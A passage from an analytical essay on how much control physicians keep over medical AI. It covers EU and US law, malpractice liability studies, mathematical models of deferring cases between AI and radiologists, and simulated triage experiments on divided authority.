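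Whether Article 22 applies then depends on the meaning of "solely". In guidelines of 2018, the European data protection authorities said that a token human gesture does not take a decision outside the article. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data. By that standard, if a radiologist signs every "normal" rating without reviewing it, the decision is still solely automated, even though he formally has final authority. Of the rules compared here, this one comes closest to distinguishing sign-off from control.

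In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The German credit agency SCHUFA had argued that it only calculated scores and that banks decided on loans. A hospital might similarly argue that its program only rates the film and that the GP decides what to do next. But a GP who receives a normal chest report and sends the patient home has also drawn strongly on it. The judgment concerned credit, and whether a court would extend it to a radiology report is an open question.

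Article 22 may also change. The Commission proposed rewording it in November 2025 as part of a wider reform of digital law. The member states' governments announced their negotiating position in a Council of the EU press release of 21 October, *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* that talks with the Parliament would start once its members had agreed a position. The existing article applies until the Parliament and the Council adopt a text.

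### The clinician must be able to inspect the basis

American law gives developers an incentive to make clinical software explain its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and so from review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, software must display or analyse medical information and support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on it. It must not process medical images or signals from diagnostic devices.

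That last requirement excludes the chest-film program, even if it explains its results well. The exemption suits software that, for example, reads a patient's record and lists the guideline-recommended drugs for her blood pressure.

To make independent review possible, the FDA's 2022 guidance recommended that developers state the software's intended use and intended patients, describe in plain language how the algorithm works and what data they used to develop and test it, and show which patient information was used or missing. The guidance also excluded software for urgent decisions, because clinicians would not have time for that review. The FDA therefore treated time as necessary for review, which Article 14 does not do explicitly.

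In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its approach to software that gives one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Its 2022 guidance generally treated such software as a device. Under the revised guidance, the agency does not enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. Developers therefore don't have to pad a list with poor alternatives, but more clinicians will see a single answer. Kempt and colleagues worried that such an answer reduces the physician's role to confirming or denying it.

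The exemption covers how a developer designs and describes a product. It does not require anyone to review the basis for a recommendation, and a physician who never opens the explanation breaks no rule. Developers can still sell opaque software after the FDA has reviewed it as a device. The FDA has also authorised systems that need no clinician to interpret the result, starting in 2018 with a program that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease.

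### Someone must be accountable

Professional bodies have more freedom than legislators to describe the physician's role. The AMA's framework *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (August 2026) lists five enduring responsibilities: preserving trust through human connection, exercising and promoting clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the responsible use of technology, and advancing the profession. Physicians remain responsible for weighing evidence and risks and making decisions that fit each patient's circumstances and goals.

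The framework calls for physicians to help define which responsibilities should stay with them, which technology can safely support, and where human oversight remains essential. It explicitly does not aim to preserve every task physicians do today. This leaves room for delegation as long as physicians help decide what to delegate, though the framework does not specify which decisions those are. Physicians should step in when technology fails an individual patient. The framework also calls for preserving their independent expertise, without which they could not oversee the technology.

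Two months earlier, the AMA's delegates had taken a firmer position on autonomous tools. In *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, the association's own report of its annual meeting, Henry says they decided to lobby for laws requiring such tools to have auditable data on safety and efficacy and to work within a physician-led team, "at the direction of the treating physician". The editor's note links the debate to Utah's pilot of autonomous prescribing. However, "at the direction of" is weaker than "with the approval of", because a GP who orders an AI-read film might be said to direct the AI's use without approving its reading.

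Delegates at the same meeting also called for insurers to give the physician and the patient the specific clinical logic, sources and version history of any AI tool used in a refusal, and for audits at least once a year. For clinical decision support, the AMA committed to promoting enough transparency for physicians to make sound decisions, which may include disclosing how strong the evidence behind a recommendation is. The association will argue for these policies, but they do not bind hospitals.

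In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, the legal scholar Nicholson Price (2026) argues that the idea of final physician responsibility poorly reflects the reality of modern medical technology and practice. He divides the governance of medical AI into three levels. The FDA or national laboratories can check a product centrally, and a hospital can check that it works on its own patients. A large share of the work still falls to the individual clinician, who presumably knows the patient and the setting and is supposed to ensure that the system is used safely. Price calls this a hefty burden and cites a growing body of research showing that clinicians are poorly prepared for it. He asks policymakers to set standards that allow for variation among the humans in the loop.

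The chest film example supports much of this argument. An analysis of several thousand films, which a regulator or a large hospital can run, would reveal the collarbone problem. A radiologist cannot discover it from one film, and might need years of follow-up to suspect it. But central and local checks measure how often the program fails, and someone still has to notice when it fails a particular patient. Price's argument is strongest against making the physician the only safeguard. It is a much better reason to make hospitals and manufacturers share the blame when a physician doesn't reject a faulty output than to take away the physician's power to reject one.

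### What a physician risks by following or rejecting the AI

Malpractice cases usually depend on the standard of care, meaning what a competent physician would have done in the same circumstances. A patient has to show that her physician fell short of it and that this caused her harm. Courts generally rely on medical experts to say what the standard was.

In a 2019 article, *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked through how American law would treat physicians who follow or reject an AI's advice. Physicians who give standard treatment on the AI's recommendation are safe from liability even if the patient does badly. They are also safe if they give standard treatment when the AI recommends something unusual, even if the AI was right. They are exposed to liability if they follow unusual advice that turns out to be wrong. On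 this analysis, the law encourages physicians to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, which would forgo much of its benefit, at least until following AI becomes part of the standard of care.

Giorgetti and colleagues doubt that the physician should bear all the liability. They argue that an X-ray machine only captures the patient's condition, whereas decision support combines the patient's data with medical knowledge and delivers a recommendation that someone could follow without further thought. They therefore see the resulting decision as joint. In their example, a clinic buys a system that outperforms humans at detecting sepsis or planning cancer treatment. The clinic reduces physicians' role to checking the output and gives them more patients because checking is quick. Most physicians would then probably accept whatever the system suggests and become what Elish and Hwang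 called "liability sponges", an idea close to the moral crumple zone.

The example is invented, and calling software a "decision-maker" does not settle who should pay. It matters more in practice that the clinic designed the workflow. Several parties can share liability for one injury, but Giorgetti and colleagues expect the physician's share to exceed his real part in the decision, which would shield the manufacturer and the hospital. They also think Article 14 could make this worse. The Act does not regulate liability, but it assigns people an oversight role, which makes a failure of oversight easier to attribute to them. They recommend training and enough time to evaluate outputs, and they doubt that explanations alone will help.

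The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will shift some of the burden onto software makers. Member states were given until 9 December 2026 to adopt it. The directive treats software as a product, so a patient injured by a defective program can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. The patient must still show that the program was defective, and a single missed finding may not be enough.

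### What mock jurors decide

Legal analysis cannot establish how jurors will react to a physician who overrules an AI system. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested lay reactions in a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each participant judged the physician's liability in one of four scenarios, in which the AI recommended either standard or non-standard treatment, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

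Physicians who accepted the AI's recommendation of standard treatment fared better than those who rejected it, but rejecting a recommendation of non-standard treatment gave no similar protection. The second result departs from the 2019 analysis, which predicted that physicians who kept to standard treatment would be clearly safer. These participants seem to have considered following the AI reasonable in itself.

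*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) examined a situation closer to the woman's case. More than 1,300 American adults read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the patient.

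| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it and the radiologist did not | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Compared with using no AI, rejecting a correct AI warning raised the share who sided against the radiologist by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. When the radiologist and the AI both missed the abnormality, the share was not statistically different from the share with no AI. A radiologist who signs the woman's film as normal should therefore expect little protection from the AI having also read it as normal.

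Telling participants how often the AI was wrong changed their verdicts. In the brain-bleed case, 72.9 per cent found against the radiologist who had rejected the AI's warning, but this fell to 48.8 per cent when participants were told that half of the AI's warnings were false alarms. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, the share fell from 50.0 to 34.0 per cent when participants were told that only 1 per cent of the AI's negative results were wrong. The same information made less difference in the cancer case.

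In both experiments, participants individually judged a short written scenario. Real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate together, and in much of Europe judges decide such cases without a jury. Every scenario also ended in harm, so the experiments cannot measure how often each choice leads to a lawsuit.

### Agreement and defensive overruling

If radiologists expect verdicts like these, liability will affect their decisions differently depending on what the AI reports. Suppose the program had flagged the shadow in the woman's lung and the radiologist believed it was an old scar. If he rejects the warning and is wrong, her lawyer can show that the hospital's software had found the cancer. Before the hospital had AI, a missed faint shadow left no such record. Recommending a CT scan is therefore safer for him, even if his judgement is sound. He formally keeps final authority but decides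 out of fear of a lawsuit, much as doctors did when they saw a high NarxCare score.

When the program rates the film normal, by contrast, the physician has a legal motive to overrule it whenever he is in doubt, because its agreement protects him little and a needless CT scan seldom causes an injury large enough to sue over. Doing so might save this woman, but across thousands of patients it would also produce many scans of old scars. A high override rate could therefore reflect legal caution as much as careful judgement.

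Treatment decisions may produce a third pattern. If the AI recommends the standard drug, the results of Tobia and colleagues favour accepting it, even when the physician has a good reason to depart from the standard for an unusual patient. Recording that reason might help the physician in court, but neither experiment tested this.

These predictions about physicians are based on laypeople's verdicts. Physicians may misjudge what jurors would do, or think little about it when they have many films left to read. The brain-bleed results suggest that a hospital could weaken the pressure by measuring its program's false alarms and misses and giving those figures to its radiologists. The figures would help radiologists decide when to disagree with the program and give them evidence to defend the disagreement later.

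## Mathematical models of which cases to hand over

A hospital that has measured its program's false alarms and misses can also use those figures to decide which films a radiologist reads at all. The mathematics is short, and most of the difficulty is in the numbers people put into it.

### The basic rule

If the AI decides a case, the expected cost is the AI's chance of error multiplied by the cost of the error. If the physician decides, it is the physician's chance of error multiplied by the cost of the error, plus the cost of the physician's time. The AI should decide when its route is cheaper:

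*AI's chance of error × cost of error < physician's chance of error × cost of error + cost of physician's time*

In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) model the choice of which cases to hand over as minimizing a total loss, which includes a penalty each time the system consults a human. If there were no such penalty and all errors were equally bad, the rule would be to give each case to whoever is more likely to be right.

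Some medical errors are worse than others. Suppose a radiology department assigns a loss of 1,000 points to a missed cancer, 20 to a needless CT scan and 2 to a radiologist's reading. The program estimates a 3 per cent chance of cancer on the coughing woman's film, so reporting it as normal unread has an expected loss of 30 points. If a radiologist misses a quarter of the cancers on such films and orders a needless scan for 5 patients in 100, the expected loss is 7.5 points for misses, 1 for scans and 2 for time. The total of 10.5 is less than 30, so her film goes to the radiologist.

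If the AI had put the chance of cancer at 0.3 per cent, the expected penalty would be 3 points for the AI's decision and 3.75 for the radiologist's, so the AI would decide. The two penalties are equal at 0.4 per cent. If the department counted a missed cancer as 2,000 points, that threshold would fall to 0.2 per cent and the radiologist would read the film.

### Splitting a thousand scans

In a hypothetical example, a physician and an AI each make 50 errors in 1,000 scans. These totals give no reason to prefer either, but the two err on different scans.

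| Who decides | 800 scans where the AI is confident | Other 200 scans | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 8 errors | 42 errors | 50 errors |
| The physician | 32 errors | 18 errors | 50 errors |
| The AI decides the 800 and the physician the 200 | 8 errors | 18 errors | 26 errors |

Splitting the scans between the physician and the AI removes nearly half the errors, although neither becomes more accurate. The gain comes from using the AI's confidence to separate scans where it errs 1 per cent of the time from those where it errs 21 per cent of the time. If confidence were unrelated to either's errors, each would make 40 errors on the 800 scans and 10 on the 200, and splitting them would still leave 50.

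If the hospital gives the physician final authority over all 1,000 scans, he must also review the AI's 800 results. He catches 4 of its 8 errors but wrongly reverses 16 correct results. That leaves 20 errors on those scans and 38 in total, 12 more than if he had left the AI's results alone. Seeing those results helps him, since he would make 32 errors on the 800 scans by himself, but he still makes more errors than the AI. If he approves all 800 results without reviewing them, the total stays at 26.

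This reviewer can tell the AI's wrong results from its correct ones, since he rejects half of the wrong ones and only 2 per cent of the correct ones. His review still fails because there are 792 correct results and eight wrong ones, so he rejects about 16 correct results and four wrong ones.

Catching more errors would not be enough to make this review beneficial. Even if the physician caught all eight, his 16 wrong reversals would bring the total for the 1,000 scans to 34 errors, compared with 26 without review. The table gives the total at different catch rates and numbers of wrong reversals.

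| AI errors caught | No wrong reversals | 2 wrong reversals | 4 wrong reversals | 16 wrong reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 (25%) | 24 | 26 | 28 | 40 |
| 4 of 8 (50%) | 22 | 24 | 26 | 38 |
| 6 of 8 (75%) | 20 | 22 | 24 | 36 |
| 8 of 8 (100%) | 18 | 20 | 22 | 34 |

Review reduces errors only when physicians correct more of the AI's results than they spoil. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) implies the same condition, because its definition of synergy requires the human and the AI together to be more accurate than either alone. In seven clinical case studies, the paper also reports a "dominance trap", in which clinicians may stop correcting an AI that is much more accurate than they are, and the combination gains nothing. Experiments with clinicians are needed to measure how often physicians catch errors and how often they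 introduce them.

So far the example has counted all errors equally. If the AI rated all 800 films normal, its errors are missed cancers, and the physician's wrong reversals lead to needless CT scans. At the department's original point values, the four cancers he finds add 4,000 points, the 16 needless scans subtract 320, and reading the 800 films subtracts 1,600. Review then gains 2,080 points overall, even though it raises the number of errors from 26 to 38. It would lose points if a missed cancer counted for less than 480.

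### Why a physician may sign without reading

A physician who approves 800 results unread need not be lazy or subject to automation bias. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who weighs the benefit of a correct result against the effort of getting it. The worker chooses how often to delegate a task to the AI and how hard to check what comes back. The chance of a correct result is

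*(1 − d) × w + d × a + d × (1 − a) × f × w*

Here *d* is the probability that the worker delegates, *w* and *a* are the worker's and the AI's chances of getting the task right, and *f* is the chance that checking uncovers an AI error. The terms cover, in order, tasks the worker does correctly, tasks the AI does correctly, and AI errors that the worker finds and corrects. Checking harder raises *f*, but each extra unit of effort is more burdensome and yields fewer additional errors found.

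The worker's payoff changes in proportion to *d*, so he does best by delegating either everything or nothing. He therefore works in one of three ways: he does all the tasks himself, delegates them all and checks, or delegates them all and doesn't check. A small change in his speed, his skill at finding errors or the AI's accuracy can make him switch abruptly from one to another. Huang and colleagues use this to explain why oversight may collapse suddenly. The change is smoother in a variant where each additional task he delegates carries a larger penalty.

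Under this model, a better AI can make results worse. In the paper's default figures, the worker is right 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent, and a success is worth 14 points more to the worker than a failure. Suppose a worker cannot find the AI's errors, and each task takes him 1 point of effort. Delegating would save him that point but lose him an expected 1.4 points, so he does the work himself. If the hospital buys an AI that is right 70 per cent of the time, the expected loss falls to 0.7 points, so he hands everything over unread and accuracy falls from 75 to 70 per cent.

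Huang and colleagues suggest that institutions reward the checking they can observe, which makes workers in the model check more. They also find that time limits can rule out careful checking. A hospital that sets a quota and counts signatures does the opposite of what they suggest.

The model overestimates the benefit of review in one respect, because it has no term for correct AI results that the worker wrongly reverses. It therefore cannot represent the 16 new errors in the example of the 1,000 scans.

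That omission also affects the paper's one application to medical data. Huang and colleagues fitted the model to a clinician who had read 38 chest X-rays with and without AI. Working alone, the clinician was right about all 14 possible findings on 17 films (44.7 per cent). With the AI, the clinician was right on 15 (39.5 per cent) and took about a third less time. The AI alone was right on 14 (36.8 per cent). They infer that the clinician detected about 9 per cent of the AI's errors, but this estimate depends on a difference of one film between the AI alone and the clinician with the AI. A clinician who corrected the AI's results on five films and introduced errors into four others would have produced the same figure. Huang and colleagues present this as an illustration of how to use the model, not as a test of it.

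### Training a system to choose

In practice, the department has no list of the 800 scans it can safely leave to the AI. Trained deferral models are meant to find those scans, using a method called *learning to defer*. In such a model, a classifier makes the diagnosis and a *rejector* decides whether to use it or pass the case to the physician. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1957 work on classifiers that could decline to answer. In 2018, Madras and colleagues modelled what happens after the program declines, and in 2020 Mozannar and Sontag worked out a sound way to train the classifier and rejector together.

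The rejector is the program that assigns each scan to either the classifier or the physician. During training on past scans, it loses a point whenever the decision-maker it chose was wrong. The rejector that loses the fewest points hands a scan to the physician when the physician is at least as likely as the classifier to be right.

A training algorithm cannot easily work with a score that jumps from zero to one, so Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a smoother one. Their method treats "hand over" as a possible answer alongside the diagnoses. For each training scan, the algorithm raises the score of the correct diagnosis, and also that of "hand over" if the physician got the scan right. When a new scan arrives, the system chooses the answer with the highest score.

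The training therefore depends on data about how physicians err. In the example of the 1,000 scans, a developer who knew only that the AI gets 42 of the 200 difficult scans wrong could not tell whether to hand them over. If the physician got 60 of the 200 wrong, the AI should keep the difficult scans as well.

Data from human readers are scarce. Researchers usually simulate the readers, according to *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026). For clinical decisions more open-ended than reading a scan, it is also unclear when handing over is right. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), which tests language models on synthetic patients with incomplete information, notes that no clinically validated label exists for when deferral is appropriate, so it always counts a deferral as the absence of a decision rather than as a correct decision.

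### From CoDoC to deferral with guidance

CoDoC (complementarity-driven deferral to clinical workflow) applied the idea to medical images in 2023. It uses the AI's confidence score to decide whether to accept the AI's result or send the case through the usual clinical process. *MPD²-Router* (2026), a paper on glaucoma screening, credits CoDoC with showing that selective deferral can improve diagnostic accuracy and reduce workload in screening.

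Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, object that CoDoC overlooks the stakes of each decision. Some decisions need a human even when the AI is confident. The basic rule can account for this by weighting errors in those decisions more heavily, which a threshold on confidence alone cannot do.

Sun and colleagues added another option to the usual choice between the AI and the physician. Their system can let the AI decide, pass the case to a radiologist who does not see the AI's result, or pass it to a radiologist who does. It sometimes withholds the result because AI advice helps radiologists with some cases and misleads them with others. Gao and colleagues similarly point out that people's answers depend on how a system presents its advice, so a designer has to choose what to show as well as when to ask a person.

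Sun and colleagues tested the system on 324 chest X-rays from a public collection in which radiologists had read X-rays with and without AI. The collection covers 14 findings for which the AI also gave an answer. Different radiologists had read different X-rays, so the researchers pooled their answers into a composite reader.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
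| Radiologists who see the AI's result | 92.3% |
| Ordinary learning to defer | 92.0% |
| Learning to defer with guidance | 97.5% |

The best version passed 38.2 per cent of cases to the radiologists. Ordinary learning to defer did no better than the AI alone, and Sun and colleagues suspect it had too little training data. On two larger collections, both kinds of deferral beat every baseline and guidance again did best, but the researchers had to simulate the readers who saw the AI's results in those tests.

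The 97.5 per cent accuracy is per finding, not per patient. The clinician Huang and colleagues studied came from the same collection and matched the experts on all 14 findings for fewer than half the films. The system chooses a decision-maker for each finding separately, so a radiologist might have to check a film for a fracture while the AI decides about fluid around the lungs. Handing over 38 per cent of the cases would therefore not spare the radiologist 62 per cent of the films.

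A rejector given only the name of the finding did as well as any other, and adding unprocessed image features made it worse. Such a rejector has to make the same choice about a given finding for every patient, so if it sends one fracture question to the AI, it sends them all. The method is meant to choose case by case, but this version produced a standing delegation by type of finding. This helps with control, because a department could print the rule on a page and debate it. But the improvement was large for such a coarse rule and was measured on only 324 films with a composite reader, so the result needs repeating with real radiologists before a hospital relies on it.

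Guidance also changes what final authority means, because the physician decides the cases that reach him but the system controls whether he sees its recommendation first. Withholding the recommendation may protect him from bad advice. If he can also request reasons, he can ask for the recommendation that was withheld to protect him.

### The York criteria

Jia and colleagues, several of them at the University of York, would have people write the rule down. In their proposal, *autonomous decision support*, each case takes one of three routes: the AI alone, the clinician alone, or the clinician with the AI's result and the reasons for it. Developers and clinicians choose the routes together by considering six factors:

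- **Type of task.** Reading images and laboratory samples suits delegation better than intensive care, where a patient's condition changes by the hour.
- **Clinical context.** The patient's history, symptoms and other tests may contain something the AI cannot take into account.
- **Criticality.** An output with greater consequences for the patient needs a human.
- **AI confidence.** The score should match how often the AI is right, but neural networks tend to be overconfident.
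- **Known weaknesses of the AI.** Cases that it tends to get wrong go to a clinician.
- **Known weaknesses of humans.** In cases that clinicians tend to get wrong, the AI supports them.

They apply this to COBIx, a program that reads biopsies of the large bowel. Blurred slides and slides with tissue from elsewhere go to a pathologist, as do biopsies from patients who may have a condition the program was not trained to recognise, such as a reaction to a stem cell transplant. The program then classifies the remaining slides. If it is confident that a slide is abnormal, a pathologist reviews it with the AI's support. If it is not confident, a pathologist reads the slide and may ask for the AI's prediction. If it is confident that the slide is normal, and the endoscopy (the camera examination during which the doctor took the sample) was also normal, an automated report could go out without review.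 If the endoscopy was abnormal, a pathologist reviews the slide.

A check like the endoscopy one could have helped the woman with the cough. A month of coughing at 61 is a reason to distrust a "normal" film, much as an abnormal endoscopy is for a "normal" biopsy. If her department's criteria used the GP's request form, her film would go to a radiologist however confident the program was. That would bring the arrangement closer to the tracking condition, because a fact about her would change who reads her film.

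The program's tendency to miss shadows behind the collarbone is harder to use when choosing which films to hand over, because nobody knows which films have a missed shadow. The department could only send the radiologist every film on which the collarbone hides a large area, or every film from a patient with suspicious symptoms.

Jia and colleagues support their proposal with an argument and an example, but do not test the complete scheme. They cite Leibig and colleagues' retrospective analysis of breast screening as the closest earlier approach. In that analysis, the AI reported scans by itself when it classified them as normal with high confidence, and warned radiologists when they missed a lesion it had detected with high confidence. Compared with unaided radiologists, sensitivity (the share of cancers found) rose by 2.6 per cent and specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared)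 by 1.0 per cent.

Jia and colleagues also warn against treating a share of cases as an equal share of pathologists' time. Between 30 and 40 per cent of large bowel biopsies are normal, and pathologists are likely to finish these fastest. Two of the proposal's co-authors, Simon Graham and David Snead, co-founded the company Histofy and hold shares in it, and another, Harriet Evans, does occasional work for it.

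### When the error rates change

These methods all rely on past error rates, but deferral can change the physician's error rate. In the example of the 1,000 scans, he makes 18 errors on the 200 difficult ones whether or not he reads the other 800. If reading only difficult scans raised his errors on them to 30, the total would be 38. If it raised them to 42, splitting the scans would have no advantage.

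In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three deferral systems on chest X-rays, about 3 per cent of which belonged to the rarer class. When set to pass on roughly a tenth of all films, the systems passed on between 38 and 48 per cent of the rarer-class films. This is a concern because a physician receiving these films would see a very different mix of patients from the one he trained on.

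Pesenti and colleagues tested whether a skewed mix of cases affects people's judgement by asking 226 participants to classify 150 images of galaxies each as smooth or not smooth. Those who got mostly one kind were less accurate on that kind than those who got an even mix. The researchers tentatively suggest that people expect some variety and begin to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times. The participants were not clinicians and the images were not medical, so the size of the effect in a hospital is unknown. Jia and colleagues expect a different distortion, in which clinicians who rarely see normal cases forget how common they are and overdiagnose.

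Physicians' performance also varies during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity fell from 82.74 per cent in the early morning to 71.70 per cent in the late morning. Their rejector tracks whether the physician's recent answers were right and hands over fewer cases when accuracy drops. It outperformed ordinary learning to defer in tests with simulated experts. In real use, someone would have to verify each answer before the rejector could count it as right or wrong, which could take months for a faint shadow on a lung. The rejector would also send a radiologist fewer cases because of a score the radiologist might never see.

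The patients may change too. Suppose the hospital starts serving a district where lung cancer is twice as common. A film that used to carry a 0.3 per cent chance of cancer now carries about 0.6 per cent, above the department's threshold of 0.4, but the program still reports 0.3 and keeps the film. Mou and colleagues assume the patient population stays the same, and Gao and colleagues hold the mix of cases fixed.

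*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver scarring that chose between an AI and a radiologist, reducing the need for the radiologist by 73.7 to 92.0 per cent. Its score for ranking patients by severity, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 on internal test data to 0.87 and 0.86 on external data, even though the designers had built in a way of adapting to new data. The drop was modest, but a department would have to measure how well the system performs on its own patients.

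Review can become worthwhile again if the patients change. Suppose the AI is still confident about the same 800 scans but now makes 40 errors on them instead of eight. A physician who still catches half the errors and wrongly changes 16 correct results removes 20 errors and adds 16. With these figures, review reduces total errors once the AI makes more than 32. At that point, splitting the scans is also no better than having the physician read them all. But the department can tell that it has passed this point only if someone has been reading some of the 800.

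### Who sets the costs and thresholds

The person who sets the parameters decides how many patients a physician sees. In learning to defer, the user sets the *coverage*, the share of cases the program decides by itself. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) shows a system adjusting the share of cases it sends to clinicians as the coverage setting changes.

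The penalty a model assigns to using a physician's time can also reduce how many cases physicians decide, though less visibly. Gao and colleagues tested policies on a sarcasm task, using a simulator fitted to real people's responses. With no penalty for consulting a person, one policy did so in 37.8 per cent of cases. The share fell to 14.1 per cent when the penalty was a tenth of that for an error, and to zero when it was a fifth. Accuracy changed little, from 78.5 to 77.6 per cent. The policy worked as intended, but a hospital manager who raised the penalty to clear a backlog could remove physicians from most decisions without changing anyone's formal authority.

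For the cases the AI keeps, control has therefore moved from the physician to whoever sets the costs, coverage and criteria. That could be a developer, a manager, a committee or the head of radiology. Jia and colleagues want clinicians and developers to design the criteria together, and expect that this will usually require the manufacturer and the hospital to cooperate. They add that removing clinicians from the AI-only route could protect them from blame for the AI's errors, though clinicians who audit those cases for the company might be blamed instead.

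A radiologist who can adjust the threshold for handing over cases may influence more patients' care than she could by reading films, while a colleague who has no say in it controls only the films that reach him. If the department buys a trained rejector with fixed settings, neither radiologist has that wider influence, and which cases reach them depends on old data and on penalties that someone else chose.

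Checking the cases that no physician sees is also hard. Radiologists can read a random sample, but good programs make few errors, so a small sample can easily miss them. If the AI has made eight errors in 800 scans, a random sample of 50 has about a 60 per cent chance of containing none of them.

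## Simulated triage experiments comparing divisions of authority

Researchers at TNO, a Dutch institute for applied research, had people run a simulated hospital ward with an AI whose level of authority varied. They studied whether a person who can overrule an AI notices the decisions worth overruling, and whether that person feels responsible for the cases the AI keeps. The mathematical models, which start from error rates for the physician and the AI, do not cover these questions.

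### The simulated ward

The participant plays the doctor on duty during a pandemic. The hospital is in "code black", the Dutch term for a crisis in which doctors can no longer treat everyone as they normally would. As patients arrive, the doctor sends each one to intensive care, to an ordinary ward, or home to be treated by a GP. In the larger of the two experiments, each round had 16 patients, three intensive-care beds and six ward beds.

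A card describes each patient's symptoms, fitness, age, gender, family situation and profession. Patients who wait for a decision get worse and may die. Two patients may both need intensive care when only one bed is free. Participants follow a simplified version of the official Dutch guidelines. For example, these favour a health worker infected on duty over an otherwise similar patient. Where the guidelines don't settle a case, participants follow their own values.

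### Advice, divided cases and supervised autonomy

The researchers compared three team designs that TNO had worked out earlier.

With *advice*, the AI estimates the patient's chances under each kind of care and recommends one. The human decides about every patient and so keeps final authority.

With *divided cases*, the AI decides about some patients and the participant decides about the rest. The participant first answers a questionnaire on whether age, gender, family situation and profession should affect who gets a bed. The AI turns the answers into a scoring rule, which it uses to decide its own cases and to choose which cases to leave to the participant.

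Under *supervised autonomy*, the program applies the same kind of rule to every patient. The human watches and can ask for reasons but cannot reverse a decision, which makes this a standing delegation.

*Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the scoring rule in full. Mild, moderate and severe symptoms are worth 1, 2 and 3 points. The program then adds or subtracts up to one point for fitness and the four social factors together. A patient with 3 points or more goes to intensive care, one with at least 2 goes to the ward, and the others go home. If no bed of the right kind is free, the patient gets the next level of care down.

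One worked example compares two patients for a participant who would give priority to older people, women, married people and care workers. Both patients have moderate symptoms and low fitness. A single male librarian aged 28 scores 1.2 and goes home, while a married female nurse aged 62 scores 2.6 and gets a ward bed. If the score had used only symptoms and fitness, and not the participant's preferences, both would have scored 1.9 and gone home.

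The full version of supervised autonomy lets people revise their answers after seeing what the program did with them, which is supposed to keep standing delegation under human control. Both TNO experiments gave each design a single round, so participants had no chance to revise their answers.

### Who divided the patients

In their abstract, Van den Bosch and colleagues say that in the divided design, the human assigns some patients to the AI. If so, participants delegated during the task and probably looked at each patient before handing that patient over.

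The appendix describes a different arrangement, in which the program hands patients to the human when their scores are within half a point of each other. If a bed shortage forces the program to give a patient less care than the score warrants, it alerts the human, who can take over that patient. The appendix mentions no right to take back any other patient.

*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version of the design in which the program also allocated the patients. It proposed who should decide about each patient, and the human could overrule the proposal for any of them. The appendix is more specific than the abstract and closer to this earlier version, so the program most likely allocated the patients in 2025 too, and participants could take some of them back. If so, the divided design provides evidence about deferral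 but little about physicians who choose which cases to delegate.

The program is meant to leave morally sensitive decisions to the human, but the two patients show how it can fail to do so. Their scores are 1.4 points apart, so the program does not treat them as a close call. If a ward bed is free and nobody else has a similar score, it gives the nurse the bed and sends the librarian home without consulting anyone, even though a moral preference made the difference. This can happen because the rule detects close scores and shortages, which overlap only partly with moral sensitivity.

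### What seven health professionals said

Van der Waa and colleagues tested the three designs with seven health professionals. According to the methods section, four had done triage as volunteers (for the Red Cross, for example) and three worked in a hospital, though the introduction describes the participants as ambulance nurses. One participant missed the divided design because of a technical fault. The participants thought aloud as they worked, and an interviewer questioned them afterwards. On average, they rated the simulation's match with real triage at 76 out of 100, though two found the pace too fast.

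Most of the seven professionals felt adequately in control when the AI only advised and they made the final decision, and five ranked that design first. But when the advice differed from their own opinion, many took this as a sign to change their decision. They overestimated the expertise behind the advice. One reasoned that "all those other doctors probably know best", but the researchers had built the advice from the majority choices of ten non-experts, who sorted the same patients with no limit on beds.

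Participants liked that the work went faster when cases were divided between them and the program, and they valued being able to overrule the allocation. However, most found it hard to keep an overview, because every bed the program filled was one they could no longer use for their own patients. They felt they had to watch its cases as well as theirs. A couple stopped watching because they had seen the program follow the values they had stated. Average agreement with "I felt responsible for the well-being of patients" was 4.58 out of 5 when the program gave advice and 4.16 when cases were divided.

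This difficulty may be smaller in radiology. An AI's report on one chest film uses up nothing that the next patient needs, so a radiologist could ignore the AI's films without making mistakes on his own films. But the patients whose films he ignored would still depend on the AI alone.

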